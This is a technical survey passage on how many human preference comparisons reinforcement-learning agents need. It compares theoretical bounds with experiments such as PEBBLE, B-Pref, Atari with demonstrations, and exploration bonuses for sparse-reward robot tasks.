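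Those totals do imply a very poor labeller, who gives a thumbs up to half of all failures and 73% of successes. For labellers who are right 95% of the time, the scores would have to be about −3 for a failure and +3 for a success, and κ would be 21. κ does not grow with the length of the run. The main difficulty is still that two runs seldom differ in outcome, and taking more clips from a failed run does not help, because none of them shows a success.

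Two failed clips have a reward difference of zero, which is where the curve is steepest. A comparison between them would therefore be very sensitive to a difference in reward if there were one.

#### What experiments show about clip length

Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were more useful per clip but less useful per frame, so the best length depends on whether labelling is limited more by the number of answers people can give or by the amount of footage they can watch.

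Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, hold the footage constant. Their method trains the policy directly on comparisons, without a reward model. They argue that many short clips give more information than a few long ones of the same total length, but their own analysis favours a medium length. They assume that a person judges a clip by the rewards in it plus a guess at how well the agent will do afterwards. If the guess is off by up to ν, the error in estimating the policy's value is at most

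$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{L\ln(2/\delta)}{T}} + \gamma^{L-1}\nu$$

with probability 1 − δ. L is the length of a clip in steps, T is the total number of steps that people watch per update, and γ, slightly below 1, is the discount applied to each later step. Longer clips mean fewer clips, which increases the sampling error on the left. They also make the person's guess about the future less important, which shrinks the term on the right.

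In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, Assmus and colleagues tried clips of 5 to 40 steps with six budgets, averaging the results over 4,000 training runs per setting. The best length rose with the budget, as the bound implies. They also compared their method with three others that evaluate whole trajectories, on three simulated robots. With the longest runs, at least one of their three clip lengths beat all the alternatives on every robot. This comparison favours their method, because someone with a new task wouldn't know in advance which length to use.

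In a sparse task, two clips in which the door stays shut earn the same reward, but people can still prefer the one that ends with the gripper on the handle if they count what is likely to happen next. Assmus and colleagues assume that people predict what the agent's current policy will do. Suppose an untrained arm goes on to open the door 1% of the time from the handle and 0.1% of the time from elsewhere. If success is worth 1, a person would prefer the better clip only 50.2% of the time. For labels to be useful this early in training, people have to judge what a competent agent could do from that position.

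### Features that don't matter

The dimension d in these bounds counts all the features the learner has to consider, including those with no effect on the reward. Adding 190 irrelevant features to ten relevant ones raises d from 10 to 200, which increases the κd⁷/ε² formula by a factor of more than a billion. Bounds for summed scores that are linear in the features grow more slowly, with d², and would increase by a factor of 400.

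In *Boosting Robustness in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Sparsity*, Muslimani, Grooten and colleagues (2024) added noise features to the observations of simulated robots until up to 95% of the inputs were irrelevant, and used a scripted teacher. Their method, R2N, repeatedly removes weak connections from the neural networks and grows new ones elsewhere, to focus the networks on the relevant inputs. It outperformed several other preference-learning methods. Irrelevant inputs evidently handicap an ordinary reward model, but a learner designed for mostly irrelevant inputs can reduce this handicap, and the bounds do not account for that reduction.

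Elahi and colleagues' agent had to weigh only seven numbers, which a person had already chosen. A real robot's camera image contains many thousands of pixels, most of them irrelevant to whether a door is open. The choice of features can therefore matter as much as the number of labels.

### Exploring before asking

In Chatterji and colleagues' set-up, every run has a label, including those the agent makes only to find out where a corridor leads, which need no human judgement. On the 150-cell grid, the terms for learning the environment alone give a figure of more than 10 billion labelled runs for an average shortfall of 0.1.

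*How to Query Human Feedback Efficiently in RL?* proposes separating exploration from labelling. The agent first collects a varied set of unlabelled trajectories, chosen so that comparing them will identify the hidden reward. People then compare pairs of these trajectories. According to the paper's analysis, this takes fewer labels than earlier methods when the reward is linear in known features, even if the agent doesn't know in advance how the environment works.

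For a sparse task, this moves part of the work from people to the simulator or the robot. It works only if exploration reaches the goal, or at least the states on the way to it. Efroni and colleagues note that when exploration is hard, the number of runs that plain policy-gradient methods need can grow exponentially with H. The algorithms in the theorems avoid this by directing the agent to unfamiliar states, which is feasible when the agent can keep a count for each of 150 cells but much harder with camera images.

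Another line of work turns preference learning into ordinary reinforcement learning. If many people compare the same two runs and a share P of them prefers run A, solving the preference formula for the reward gives a difference in total reward of ln(P/(1 − P)). Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, estimate rewards by comparing new runs with a fixed reference run, then pass the estimates to a standard algorithm that tolerates small errors. They conclude that learning from preferences is not fundamentally much harder than learning from rewards.

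The number of answers can still be large. Assmus and colleagues use the same inversion with 50 simulated answers per pair. The estimate has a standard error of about 0.32 if the true difference is 1, and about 0.67 if it is 3. If the true difference is 6, there is an 88% chance that all 50 answers agree, and the formula then gives an infinite estimate. With runs of 1,000 steps and clips of 20, their method would use 2,250 pairs per update, which comes to more than 11 million answers over 100 updates. They acknowledge that it suits only settings where feedback is easy to get.

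A reduction of this kind also can't make a sparse reward dense. If the reference run is a failure, comparing it with another failure 50 times only confirms that both rewards are zero. The standard algorithm then has to solve the original sparse-reward problem, and reading the reward now takes human time.

### What the bounds leave out

None of these theorems covers neural networks, which are the reward models used in published experiments. A network learns its features during training instead of starting with a fixed list, so d has no obvious value. A network that has already learned useful features from other data could need far fewer labels than its number of inputs suggests, and one that learns the wrong features could need more.

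The missing constants also matter in practice. Elahi and colleagues found the exploration bonus from their proof too large to use, so they replaced it with 10/√n, where n is the number of runs so far. Their guarantee therefore doesn't cover the algorithm they ran. Theorists often simplify this way, but experiments like theirs provide little evidence about whether the bounds are close to the truth.

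The theorems cover only random human error, where a person's answers follow the S-curve and mistakes on different runs are independent, so they average out with enough labels. Elahi and colleagues went a little further by replacing 10% or more of the ratings with random ones, and learning slowed as the share rose. They didn't test consistent mistakes in one direction. If a camera angle makes a nearly shut door look open, every annotator may mark it as a success, and more labels from the same camera will make the reward model more confident in the mistake.

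## How many comparisons have been enough in published experiments?

The theorems require far more labels than anyone has used to train a robot, so a practical estimate has to come from experiments. Researchers usually test two or three round-number label budgets and report how well the agent did with each. A budget that worked is therefore an upper limit on what the task needed, and it holds only for that algorithm and kind of teacher.

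### The 2017 results

Christiano and colleagues used eight simulated robotics tasks, including hopping, walking, swimming, reaching for a target and balancing a pendulum. People made 700 comparisons per task, which takes about 35 minutes to an hour, and the agents did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. The human results come from a single run per task. In other runs, a scripted teacher made 350, 700 or 1,400 comparisons, and with 1,400 the agents did slightly better than with the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suspect the reward model had learned to give credit for behaviour that usually leads to a high reward, which would make the learned reward easier to follow than the true one. The same effect could help on a sparse task, but only once some clips contain the reward.

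The true rewards in these tasks are simple functions of distances, positions and speeds, at most quadratic in the reward model's inputs. A quadratic function of 20 numbers has 231 coefficients, so 700 answers is ample. The annotators also judged partial progress. For the one-legged Hopper, they were told to rank movement to the right first, then standing still, then moving left, and to settle ties by the height of the robot's centre, so they could still prefer one of two clips in which the robot gets nowhere. The pendulum task is the closest to a sparse one, and its annotators were told to expect "a lot of ties where the pendulum has fallen".

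Atari games were harder. The reward model had to work from screen images, and people answered 5,500 queries per game. With a scripted teacher, 3,300 labels were enough to match or nearly match training on the true reward in Pong and BeamRider. In Seaquest and Qbert the agents got close but learned more slowly, and in Space Invaders and Breakout they improved a lot without catching up. Agents trained on human labels usually did as well as those trained on the same number of scripted labels, or slightly worse. In Qbert, the agent trained on human labels never cleared the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are hard to judge. In Enduro, the agent trained on human labels did better than the one trained on the true score.

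Pong has few scoring events, but an untrained player constantly concedes points. A scripted teacher can therefore rank clips from the first comparison, preferring those in which the player doesn't lose a point. When a robot arm has to open a door, the same teacher has no basis for preferring one clip to another if the door stays shut in both.

Christiano and colleagues also taught three behaviours for which nobody had written a reward, and labelled the clips themselves. The Hopper learned from 900 comparisons to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time. A two-legged robot learned from 800 comparisons to run on one leg. A driving agent in Enduro learned from about 1,300 to keep level with other cars, although changes in the background confused it. These figures are encouraging for sparse tasks, since random movement rarely produces a backflip. But a person can see partial progress,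 such as one robot tipping further back than another, and the researchers judged success only by watching the result.

### PEBBLE

Lee and colleagues designed PEBBLE to need fewer comparisons. It starts with a phase in which nobody labels anything. For 10,000 steps, the agent's only reward is for novelty:

$$r = \ln \lVert s - s_k \rVert$$

Here s is the agent's current state and s_k is its k-th nearest neighbour among the states it has stored. The reward is −2.3 if that neighbour is 0.1 away and 0 if it is 1 away, though PEBBLE also rescales these values during training. The agent therefore learns to seek out states unlike those it has already visited, so the first clips that people see show more than flailing.

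The teacher then answers a batch of comparison queries at regular intervals, and three networks, which together serve as the reward model, train on all the answers so far. In the runs with 1,400 comparisons on two of the locomotion tasks, the teacher answered 140 queries every 20,000 steps, or about every 20 trajectories, until the budget ran out after ten sessions.

Between sessions, the agent trains with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that stores past experience and learns from it many times. Christiano and colleagues used algorithms that learned from each batch of experience and then discarded it, which wastes experience but works well with a changing reward model. With SAC, the stored rewards go out of date when the reward model changes. For example, an early version might give a reward of 0.8 for holding the gripper near the ceiling, and the next batch of answers might lower this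 to −0.2, but the agent's memory would still contain 0.8. PEBBLE therefore recomputes the reward of every stored step each time the reward model changes. On a simulated four-legged robot, this relabelling improved performance considerably, and the exploration phase improved it further.

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE with a scripted teacher on three locomotion tasks (Cheetah-run, Walker-walk and Quadruped-walk), with budgets of 400, 700 and 1,400 comparisons. At 1,400, it performed as well as SAC trained on the true reward. Preference PPO, their updated version of the 2017 method, did not perform as well as PPO trained on the true reward, even with up to 2,100 comparisons.

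Manipulation tasks took many more comparisons. Lee and colleagues used six robot-arm tasks from the simulated Meta-world suite and varied the starting and goal positions. The budgets were 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 comparisons for Drawer Close, Window Open, Door Open and Button Press, and 25,000 and 50,000 for Sweep Into and Drawer Open. PEBBLE matched SAC trained on the true reward on all six. At the 750 answers an hour that people managed in Atari, 10,000 comparisons would take more than 13 hours and 50,000 would take about 67 hours.

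The runs that the researchers labelled themselves used far fewer comparisons and took at most an hour of work each. A cart learned to swing a pole from 50 comparisons, the Hopper learned a backflip from 50, and the four-legged robot learned to wave a front leg from 200. The Walker learned to walk on both legs, also from 200, whereas an agent trained on the benchmark's hand-written reward had reached the maximum score while walking on only one leg.

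### B-Pref and its faulty teachers

The scripted teacher in the PEBBLE experiments never makes a mistake. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark around teachers that do. The teacher's basic rule is a version of the preference formula with two extra settings:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta (R_A - R_B)}}, \qquad R = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t} r_t$$

H is the number of steps in a clip and r_t is the true reward at step t. A large β makes the teacher's choices more consistent, and a γ below 1 makes the teacher give more weight to rewards near the end of the clip.

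The faultless teacher, Oracle, always prefers the clip with the higher total. Each of the other five differs from it in one respect:

- Stoc sets β to 1, so it errs mostly on close calls. If the totals differ by 0.5, it picks the better clip 62% of the time, and if they differ by 5, more than 99% of the time.
- Mistake reverses one answer in ten, however clear the case. That is twice as many wrong answers as the 2017 method assumes.
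- Myopic sets γ to 0.9, so the last seven steps of a 50-step clip carry more than half the weight.
- Skip refuses to answer if neither clip contains much reward.
- Equal reports a tie if the two totals are close.

For Skip and Equal, the threshold is a tenth of the current policy's average reward for a clip of that length. If the agent earns 500 points in a 1,000-step trajectory, a 50-step clip earns 25 points on average, so two clips are tied under Equal when their rewards differ by less than 2.5 points.

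The benchmark has four tasks, with budgets of 500, 1,000 and 2,000 comparisons for Walker-walk and Quadruped-walk, and 10,000 and 20,000 for Button Press and Sweep Into. PEBBLE beat Preference PPO in most settings, by a wide margin on the manipulation tasks. Both methods learned fairly efficiently from the Oracle, Skip and Equal teachers, but often did poorly with Mistake and Stoc. A larger budget doesn't lower the error rate. With the Mistake teacher, going from 10,000 comparisons to 20,000 adds 9,000 correct answers and 1,000 wrong ones. Such errors should average out eventually, but they still hurt performance at these budgets. Lee and colleagues found that softening the labels, as the 2017 method does, barely helped on Walker-walk with 500 comparisons from the Mistake teacher.

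On the four-legged robot, Equal and Skip were more useful than Oracle. Oracle reports a preference even when two clips are almost identical, so the reward model has to fit a distinction that hardly matters. Ties did no harm on this robot either. With 2,000 comparisons, choosing the pairs the reward model was least sure about led to more ties than other selection rules but still produced better agents.

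### These teachers see partial progress

Lee and colleagues use dense rewards in B-Pref and leave sparse rewards to future work because these raise a separate problem of exploration. This limits what we can infer from its label counts about sparse tasks. In a task such as Door Open, a dense reward changes as the gripper approaches the handle. Given two failed clips, the teacher adds up the rewards and prefers the one in which the gripper came closer, even if the difference is too small for a person to see. Nearly every comparison therefore ranks one clip above the other.

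If the agent succeeds once in a thousand attempts, a teacher who sees only whether the door is open would give about 20 informative answers in 10,000 comparisons, while a dense teacher would give nearly 10,000. The sparse version doesn't necessarily need 500 times as many labels, because the dense teacher's orderings are partly redundant and the success rate rises as the agent learns. The ratio depends on how often the agent succeeds, so no fixed factor converts one count into the other.

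With a sparse reward, B-Pref's Oracle teacher would choose between two failures only by the order in which the clips appear. It never reports a tie and, as its rule is written, names the second clip whenever the totals are equal. The Equal teacher reports a tie when the totals differ by less than a threshold, which is a fraction of the agent's average reward. While the agent earns nothing, the threshold is zero and even identical totals don't count as a tie, so Equal would report ties only after the agent had begun to succeed.

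Papers report results on Meta-world tasks as how often the arm completes the task, which is a sparse criterion, so it is easy to miss that the labels come from a dense reward written in advance. The 2,500 to 10,000 comparisons for Door Open are budgets for training a neural network to copy that reward. Many later papers on preference learning use the same kind of scripted teacher, so the same qualification applies to their counts.

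Those counts are more relevant to people who can judge progress. Such a person ranks clear differences and calls the rest ties, which is closer to Equal than to Oracle. Equal also produced the better agents on the four-legged robot. Someone who can see only whether the door is open has to rely on the smaller number of experiments with sparse rewards.

### Drones and real robot arms

In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) trained a policy in simulation to fly drone stunts, then flew it on a real drone without further training. The main test was the powerloop, a vertical loop flown at speed. Each training run used 1,000 comparisons, according to another version of the paper, *Learning Real-World Acrobatic Flight from Human Preferences*. When a script labelled the comparisons, their method reached 88.4% of the performance of an agent trained on a hand-written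 dense reward, compared with 55.2% for standard Preference PPO.

The gap comes from changes to the reward model and to how the agent uses it. Each network predicts a mean reward for every step and also a standard deviation, which expresses how unsure it is. The predicted probability that a person prefers trajectory A to trajectory B is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m_A - m_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

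where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of a trajectory's total reward and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1.2 and 0.2 and both standard deviations are 0.5, the formula gives 92%. If both are 2, it gives 64%. The method also adds a random bonus to the reward where the networks disagree, which encourages the agent to explore there.

Merk and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,000 comparisons made by a person and flew the resulting policy on a real drone. The hand-written reward agreed with human judgement in only 60.7% of cases, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The result with scripted answers therefore measures how well 1,000 comparisons convey the hand-written reward, which only partly matches human judgement.

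Torne and colleagues collected human comparisons of whole trajectories for four tasks on real robot arms. The annotators gave a separate verdict on each pair for each of several criteria, and the training data excluded ties. With 325 pairs, the robots set a table in 94% of test runs. They plated toast in 70% with 295 pairs, folded shorts in 55% with 239, and put a cube in a chosen bowl in 81% with 250. The method averaged 75% across the four tasks, compared with 37% for imitation of successful trajectories, which uses only success labels.

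What annotators were asked mattered more than how many labels they gave. For the toast task, Torne and colleagues also collected 1,492 comparisons with a single overall verdict, about as many labels as the 295 pairs had yielded with separate criteria. The robot trained on overall verdicts plated the toast in 2 of 20 runs, compared with 14 of 20 for the one trained on separate criteria. One trajectory might use the spatula but drop the toast, while another delivers it in the robot's fingers, and an overall verdict doesn't indicate which difference decided it. The criteria also changed as the robot improved. For the shorts, annotators first commented on whether each fold happened and later on wrinkles and alignment.

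A few hundred pairs were enough for these long tasks with a sparse measure of success, but the robots didn't start from random movement. Torne and colleagues began with a policy pretrained on other robot data and a reward model built on a pretrained vision-language model, and for three of the tasks they also had 100 to 148 demonstrations. With imitation alone, the robots set the table in 68% of runs, plated the toast in 15% and folded the shorts in 10%. Even at a success rate of 10%, about 18% of random pairs are informative.

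The smallest budgets come from *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which introduces a method called VOTP. A person gave 5 labels for lifting a banana with a real robot arm and 10 for opening a drawer with it. A program then labelled another 2,000 or 3,000 pairs, and the resulting policies succeeded more often than policies trained on the human labels alone. Before anyone compared clips, the researchers had steered the arm by keyboard through 50 attempts at each task, 25 of which succeeded. At that success rate, half of all random pairs are informative if the clips show how the attempts ended. Each task had only ten test runs, and even ten successes would be compatible with a true success rate of 69%.

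*OHP-RL* (2026) offers no comparable count, because its preferences come from the moments when a person takes over from the robot.

### The label budgets side by side

The table gives the number of comparisons, or the number of trajectory pairs where people gave several verdicts per pair. The reward column describes the task's own reward or measure of success. People labelling a sparse-reward task may still judge progress.

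| Task | Study | Label budget | Teacher | Underlying reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | Christiano and colleagues | 700 | People | Dense | Nearly matched true-reward training |
| Seven Atari games | Christiano and colleagues | 5,500 | People | Game points, sparse in some games | Mixed; best in Enduro, stuck on level one in Qbert |
| Backflip; one-legged running; keeping level with cars | Christiano and colleagues | 900; 800; 1,300 | People (the researchers) | None written | Learned, judged by eye |
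| Montezuma's Revenge | Ibarz and colleagues | 6,800 | Scripted | Very sparse | 3,000 points with demonstrations, no progress without |
| Cheetah-run, Walker-walk, Quadruped-walk | Lee and colleagues (PEBBLE) | 400 to 1,400 | Scripted | Dense | Matched true-reward training at 1,400 |
| Drawer Close, Window Open, Door Open, Button Press | Lee and colleagues (PEBBLE) | 2,500 to 10,000 | Scripted | Dense | Matched true-reward training |
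| Sweep Into, Drawer Open | Lee and colleagues (PEBBLE) | 25,000 to 50,000 | Scripted | Dense | Matched true-reward training |
| Pole swing and backflip; leg wave and two-legged walk | Lee and colleagues (PEBBLE) | 50 each; 200 each | People (the researchers) | None written for the desired behaviour | Learned, judged by eye |
| Walker-walk, Quadruped-walk | Lee and colleagues (B-Pref) | 500 to 2,000 | Scripted, some faulty | Dense | Often poor when labels were wrong |
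| Button Press, Sweep Into | Lee and colleagues (B-Pref) | 10,000 to 20,000 | Scripted, some faulty | Dense | Often poor when labels were wrong |
| Drone powerloop | Merk and colleagues | 1,000 | Scripted | Dense | 88.4% of true-reward performance |
| Drone powerloop | Merk and colleagues | 1,000 | Person | None used | Flown on a real drone |
| Table setting; toast; shorts; cube in bowl | Torne and colleagues | 325; 295; 239; 250 pairs, several labels each | People | Sparse (task success) | 94%; 70%; 55%; 81% success, from a pretrained policy |
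| Lifting a banana; opening a drawer | VOTP | 5; 10, plus 2,000; 3,000 pairs labelled by a program | Person | Sparse (task success) | Better than the human labels alone, with 50 demonstrations |

### Difficulty and the lack of a single curve

The PEBBLE experiments are the best place to look for an effect of task difficulty, because they all use the same algorithm and kind of teacher. The budgets rise from at most 1,400 comparisons for locomotion to 50,000 for the hardest manipulation tasks, partly because the manipulation clips were shorter. Each comparison used two clips, which had 50 steps each for locomotion and 10 for manipulation, so 1,400 locomotion comparisons covered 140,000 steps of behaviour. The four easier manipulation tasks used 2,500 to 10,000 comparisons, which covered a similar amount, 50,000 to 200,000 steps.

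Sweep Into and Drawer Open still stand out, at 500,000 to a million steps. Drawer Close was among the tasks with smaller budgets. Pushing a drawer shut is probably easier to discover than catching its handle and pulling, which would fit the idea that tasks are harder when the agent rarely does something worth ranking. However, Lee and colleagues chose the budgets, which may therefore reflect how hard they expected each task to be.

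B-Pref gives more evidence that the clip length matters. For Sweep Into, its clips had 25 steps instead of 10, and its budgets were 10,000 and 20,000 comparisons instead of 25,000 and 50,000. Both pairs of budgets come to exactly 500,000 and one million steps. For Button Press, though, B-Pref used the same two budgets, which come to five to ten times as many steps as in the PEBBLE experiments. At least one of these budgets was far from the minimum.

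Results for the same task also depend on the algorithm. On Walker-walk, PEBBLE matched its counterpart trained on the true reward after 1,400 comparisons. With 1,000 comparisons, Merk and colleagues got an average score of 719 from standard Preference PPO and 815 from their own method, while the agent trained on the true reward scored 931. Training the Hopper to backflip used 900 comparisons in 2017 and 50 with PEBBLE, although nobody measured whether the two robots flipped equally well.

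The experiments also differ in what the agent observes. Most of the simulated robots receive a short list of joint angles and speeds, while the Atari agents and the real arms work from images. The real arms used the fewest labels of the manipulation experiments, even though images should make the reward harder to learn. Opening a drawer took up to 50,000 scripted comparisons in the PEBBLE experiments and 10 human labels with VOTP. PEBBLE's agent had to discover how to open a drawer, while VOTP's had 25 successful attempts to learn from, so the difference between the two counts mostly reflects the value of demonstrations.

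None of the experiments in the table pairs an untrained agent with a person who can judge only whether the agent reached the goal. The closest is Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent made no progress without demonstrations.

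## What happens when the untrained agent never reaches the goal?

Training on labels can fail in a sparse task for two reasons. People may have labelled too few clips for the reward model to distinguish an open door from a shut one, in which case more labels help. Or the agent may never have opened the door, so no clip shows success. More labels then help only if people can rank the failed attempts by how close they came to success, as in the chain of six steps.

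Even a reward model that perfectly copied the sparse reward might not help. In some Atari games, agents find it very hard to do well without demonstrations, even when they are trained on the true score.

A team can tell whether it is short of labels or of successes by counting the successes among the clips it has already labelled. If there are dozens and the reward model still misranks new pairs, more labels are probably worth buying. If there are none in a thousand randomly chosen clips, the success rate is very likely below 0.3%, and the team should change what the agent does before it pays for more labels.

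### Nine Atari games, with and without demonstrations

Ibarz and colleagues ran the clearest test of this. They trained agents on nine Atari games with budgets of 1,133, 1,700, 3,400 and 6,800 comparisons. Some agents learned from comparisons alone, and others also had demonstrations by an expert game tester. As a baseline, they trained agents that only copied the demonstrations. A scripted teacher made most of the comparisons. The researchers blacked out the score on the screen so that the reward model couldn't read it.

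Comparisons alone produced no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye at any budget. At the rate estimated earlier for random play in Montezuma's Revenge, the full 6,800 comparisons would contain only 0.7 informative ones on average. Without demonstrations, a larger budget also didn't help in Hero, the third game chosen for its difficult exploration.

The agents with demonstrations first learned to copy the expert. Their network estimated the future reward each action should lead to, and training pushed the estimate for the expert's action above the others by a fixed margin. The agents then played the game, and the teacher compared pairs of clips from that play (500 pairs on the full schedule). The reward model trained on these comparisons, and the agents trained on the demonstrations again, now with predicted rewards attached. The usual loop of playing, labelling and retraining began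 after that.

The demonstrations stay in the agent's memory permanently, and the current reward model rescores them whenever the agent trains on them. Once the model has learned to reward picking up a key, the agent can learn from a demonstrated route to the key that the steps along it are valuable, before it has completed the route itself.

Demonstrations helped greatly in Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye, Hero and Qbert. Agents given demonstrations in these games also improved as the number of comparisons rose, so labels became useful once there were successes to label. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single episode, improved performance significantly, and half gave scores similar to the full set.

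#### Automatic labels

Ibarz and colleagues also generated some labels automatically, by pairing each clip from the first batch of comparisons with a random clip from the demonstrations and labelling the demonstration as better. On the full schedule, this added 1,000 labels, which would have taken a person 80 minutes. Performance improved further in Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Hero.

In the games with the rarest rewards, a scripted teacher would probably have labelled many of these pairs as ties. The automatic labels give credit just for reaching places the expert went, so they serve as a crude measure of progress. Their quality depends on how well the expert plays. In Breakout they lowered performance because the expert never used the game's best trick, tunnelling through the wall and bouncing the ball behind it.

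In Private Eye, the agent trained with comparisons but no automatic labels did much worse than one that only copied the expert. Imitation is hard to beat in this game even with the true reward. A reward model trained mostly on ties may have led the agent away from a good route.

#### Scores beside training on the true reward

The table gives scores after training with 6,800 comparisons from the scripted teacher. The last column gives scores for the same algorithm trained on demonstrations and the true game score. Demonstration times assume 15 steps per second.

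| Game | Demonstrations | Expert's average score | Comparisons only | Comparisons, demonstrations and automatic labels | True reward and demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 4 episodes, 43 min | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 9 episodes, 12 min | 38 | 100 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 5 episodes, 47 min | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 5 episodes, 37 min | 71,023 | No gain from more labels | 35,000 | 106,000 |
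| Montezuma's Revenge | 5 episodes, 20 min | 33,220 | No progress | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | 3 episodes, 20 min | −8 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 5 episodes, 12 min | 72,415 | No progress | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Qbert | 5 episodes, 84 min | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 7 episodes, 64 min | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 | 12,400 |

In Private Eye and Pong, the agents trained on a learned reward beat those trained on the true reward. In Montezuma's Revenge, Qbert, Enduro and Beamrider, they reached between 62% and 79% of the true-reward agents' scores. The true-reward agents had a large advantage because they received the reward at every step, while the teacher judged less than 1% of the other agents' steps. Ibarz and colleagues report that an agent given the true reward on only 1% of its steps would perform very poorly.

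In Seaquest, the agent never learned to surface its submarine for air in any setting, because the penalty for ending a game was too small to outweigh the extra shooting time it gained by staying down. Its low score therefore has little to do with labels. In Enduro, the demonstrations hurt performance because the expert was worse at the game than the agents became.

#### Fewer labels in Qbert

In Qbert, 1,133 comparisons with demonstrations gave a better result than 6,800 comparisons without them. The demonstrations took 84 minutes and the comparisons would take a person about 91 minutes, so the total is just under three hours, compared with nine hours for the 6,800 comparisons.

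This saving may be specific to the learning algorithm. Without demonstrations, the agent scored 7,800 points in Qbert with 3,400 comparisons but only 5,800 points with 6,800 comparisons, which suggests that results vary a lot from run to run. Christiano and colleagues' agents, which used a different algorithm, scored 13,000 with 5,500 comparisons and no demonstrations. So an agent that explores a little better can reach the goal in Qbert, and Montezuma's Revenge is the better example of a game in which labels can't replace demonstrations. Across all nine games, Ibarz and colleagues estimate that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed for a given level of performance.

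The agents also depended heavily on the demonstrations throughout training. Phasing out the pressure to copy the expert raised scores in Enduro but lowered them in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In the games that relied most on demonstrations, a small difference between how the on-screen score was blacked out in the demonstrations and in live play reduced the agents' scores to zero. Robot demonstrations are therefore likely to cause trouble if the camera moves between recording and training.

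### Bonuses for exploring

Sometimes nobody can demonstrate the task, so the agent has to explore on its own. PEBBLE begins with a phase in which the agent seeks novelty, but this happens before any labels are collected, so human preferences can't guide it. Two later methods add an exploration bonus during training that depends on the labels.

Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a method called RUNE. It trains three reward models on the same comparisons, each from a different random starting point, and gives the agent the reward

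$$r = \text{mean}(\hat r_1, \hat r_2, \hat r_3) + \beta_t \, \text{sd}(\hat r_1, \hat r_2, \hat r_3), \qquad \beta_t = 0.05\,(1-\rho)^t$$

If the models predict 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 for a state, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the initial bonus is about 0.016. If all three predict 0.5, there is no bonus. Other things being equal, the agent therefore prefers states where the labels have not yet brought the models into agreement. The bonus shrinks over time, halving about every 69,000 steps at the slowest rate the researchers tried.

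Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SENIOR*, argue that uncertainty is a poor guide because many uncertain places have nothing to do with the task. Their bonus depends on the ratio

$$g(x) = \frac{f_P(x)}{f_E(x)}$$

where x is the position of the robot's gripper, f_P measures how common that position is in the preference data and f_E how common it is in the agent's recent experience. If the area around a door lock accounts for 20% of the preference data but only 2% of recent experience, the ratio there is 10. For an empty corner with 5% and 25%, it is 0.2. The method rescales these ratios to between 0 and 1 and adds them to the learned reward with a small weight that decays over time. SENIOR also chooses which clips people see, favouring pairs in which the gripper moves a lot and in different directions.

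Both groups used simulated robot-arm tasks from Meta-world and a scripted teacher. The table shows success rates at the end of training, averaged over five runs, when each method is added to PEBBLE.

| Study | Task | Comparisons | PEBBLE | With RUNE | With SENIOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Window Close | 500 | 86% | 99% | |
| Liang and colleagues | Door Open | 2,000 | 90% | 100% | |
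| Liang and colleagues | Door Unlock | 2,500 | 64% | 80% | |
| Liang and colleagues | Drawer Open | 5,000 | 94% | 99% | |
| Liang and colleagues | Sweep Into | 5,000 | 80% | 90% | |
| Ni and colleagues | Window Close | 250 | 60% | 80% | 98% |
| Ni and colleagues | Window Open | 250 | 20% | 60% | 68% |
| Ni and colleagues | Handle Press | 250 | 42% | 58% | 94% |
| Ni and colleagues | Door Lock | 250 | 82% | 54% | 92% |
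| Ni and colleagues | Door Open | 1,000 | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| Ni and colleagues | Door Unlock | 1,000 | 52% | 48% | 84% |

Five runs are few for judging differences of this size. RUNE's 80% on Door Unlock has a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, as it would if four runs always succeeded and one always failed. In the experiments by Ni and colleagues, RUNE did worse than plain PEBBLE on two of the six tasks, while SENIOR beat both on all six. SENIOR's success rate averaged 97% when they replaced PEBBLE with a stronger base method. After 200,000 steps on Door Lock, the arm concentrated on the area around the lock with SENIOR's bonus but not with RUNE's. Some of SENIOR's advantage comes from its choice of clips, which mattered most on Door Lock, while the bonus was particularly effective on Handle Press.

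For Drawer Open and Sweep Into, Liang and colleagues used a fifth as many comparisons as the original PEBBLE experiments, but their clips were five times as long, so the teacher judged the same amount of behaviour. Plain PEBBLE also reached 94% and 80% with the smaller budget, so the bonus can't explain most of the reduction in comparisons.

Neither study shows that an exploration bonus can help an agent that never reaches the goal. The teachers compared clips using Meta-world's dense reward, so they could rank failed attempts, and PEBBLE often solved the tasks without either bonus. If people could judge only the outcome, they would label pairs of failures as ties. From those ties, RUNE's three networks would probably learn to make similar predictions for familiar failures but not for places the agent hasn't been, so the bonus would still push it somewhere new. SENIOR's bonus would probably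 have no useful target until someone had a good reason to prefer one clip over another, because all the labelled clips would show failures.

### Copying the best attempts so far

*Preference-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents LOPE, a method designed for sparse rewards that has no reward model. LOPE keeps the eight best trajectories so far, as judged by a teacher who compares every new trajectory with all eight. After each batch, the agent adjusts its policy twice, once to earn more of the task's own sparse reward and once to visit the same states as the preferred trajectories. The second adjustment works even while the reward is zero everywhere.

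The distance between a new trajectory τ and a preferred one v is

$$d(\tau, v) = E[k(s_\tau, s'_\tau)] - 2E[k(s_\tau, s_v)] + E[k(s_v, s'_v)]$$

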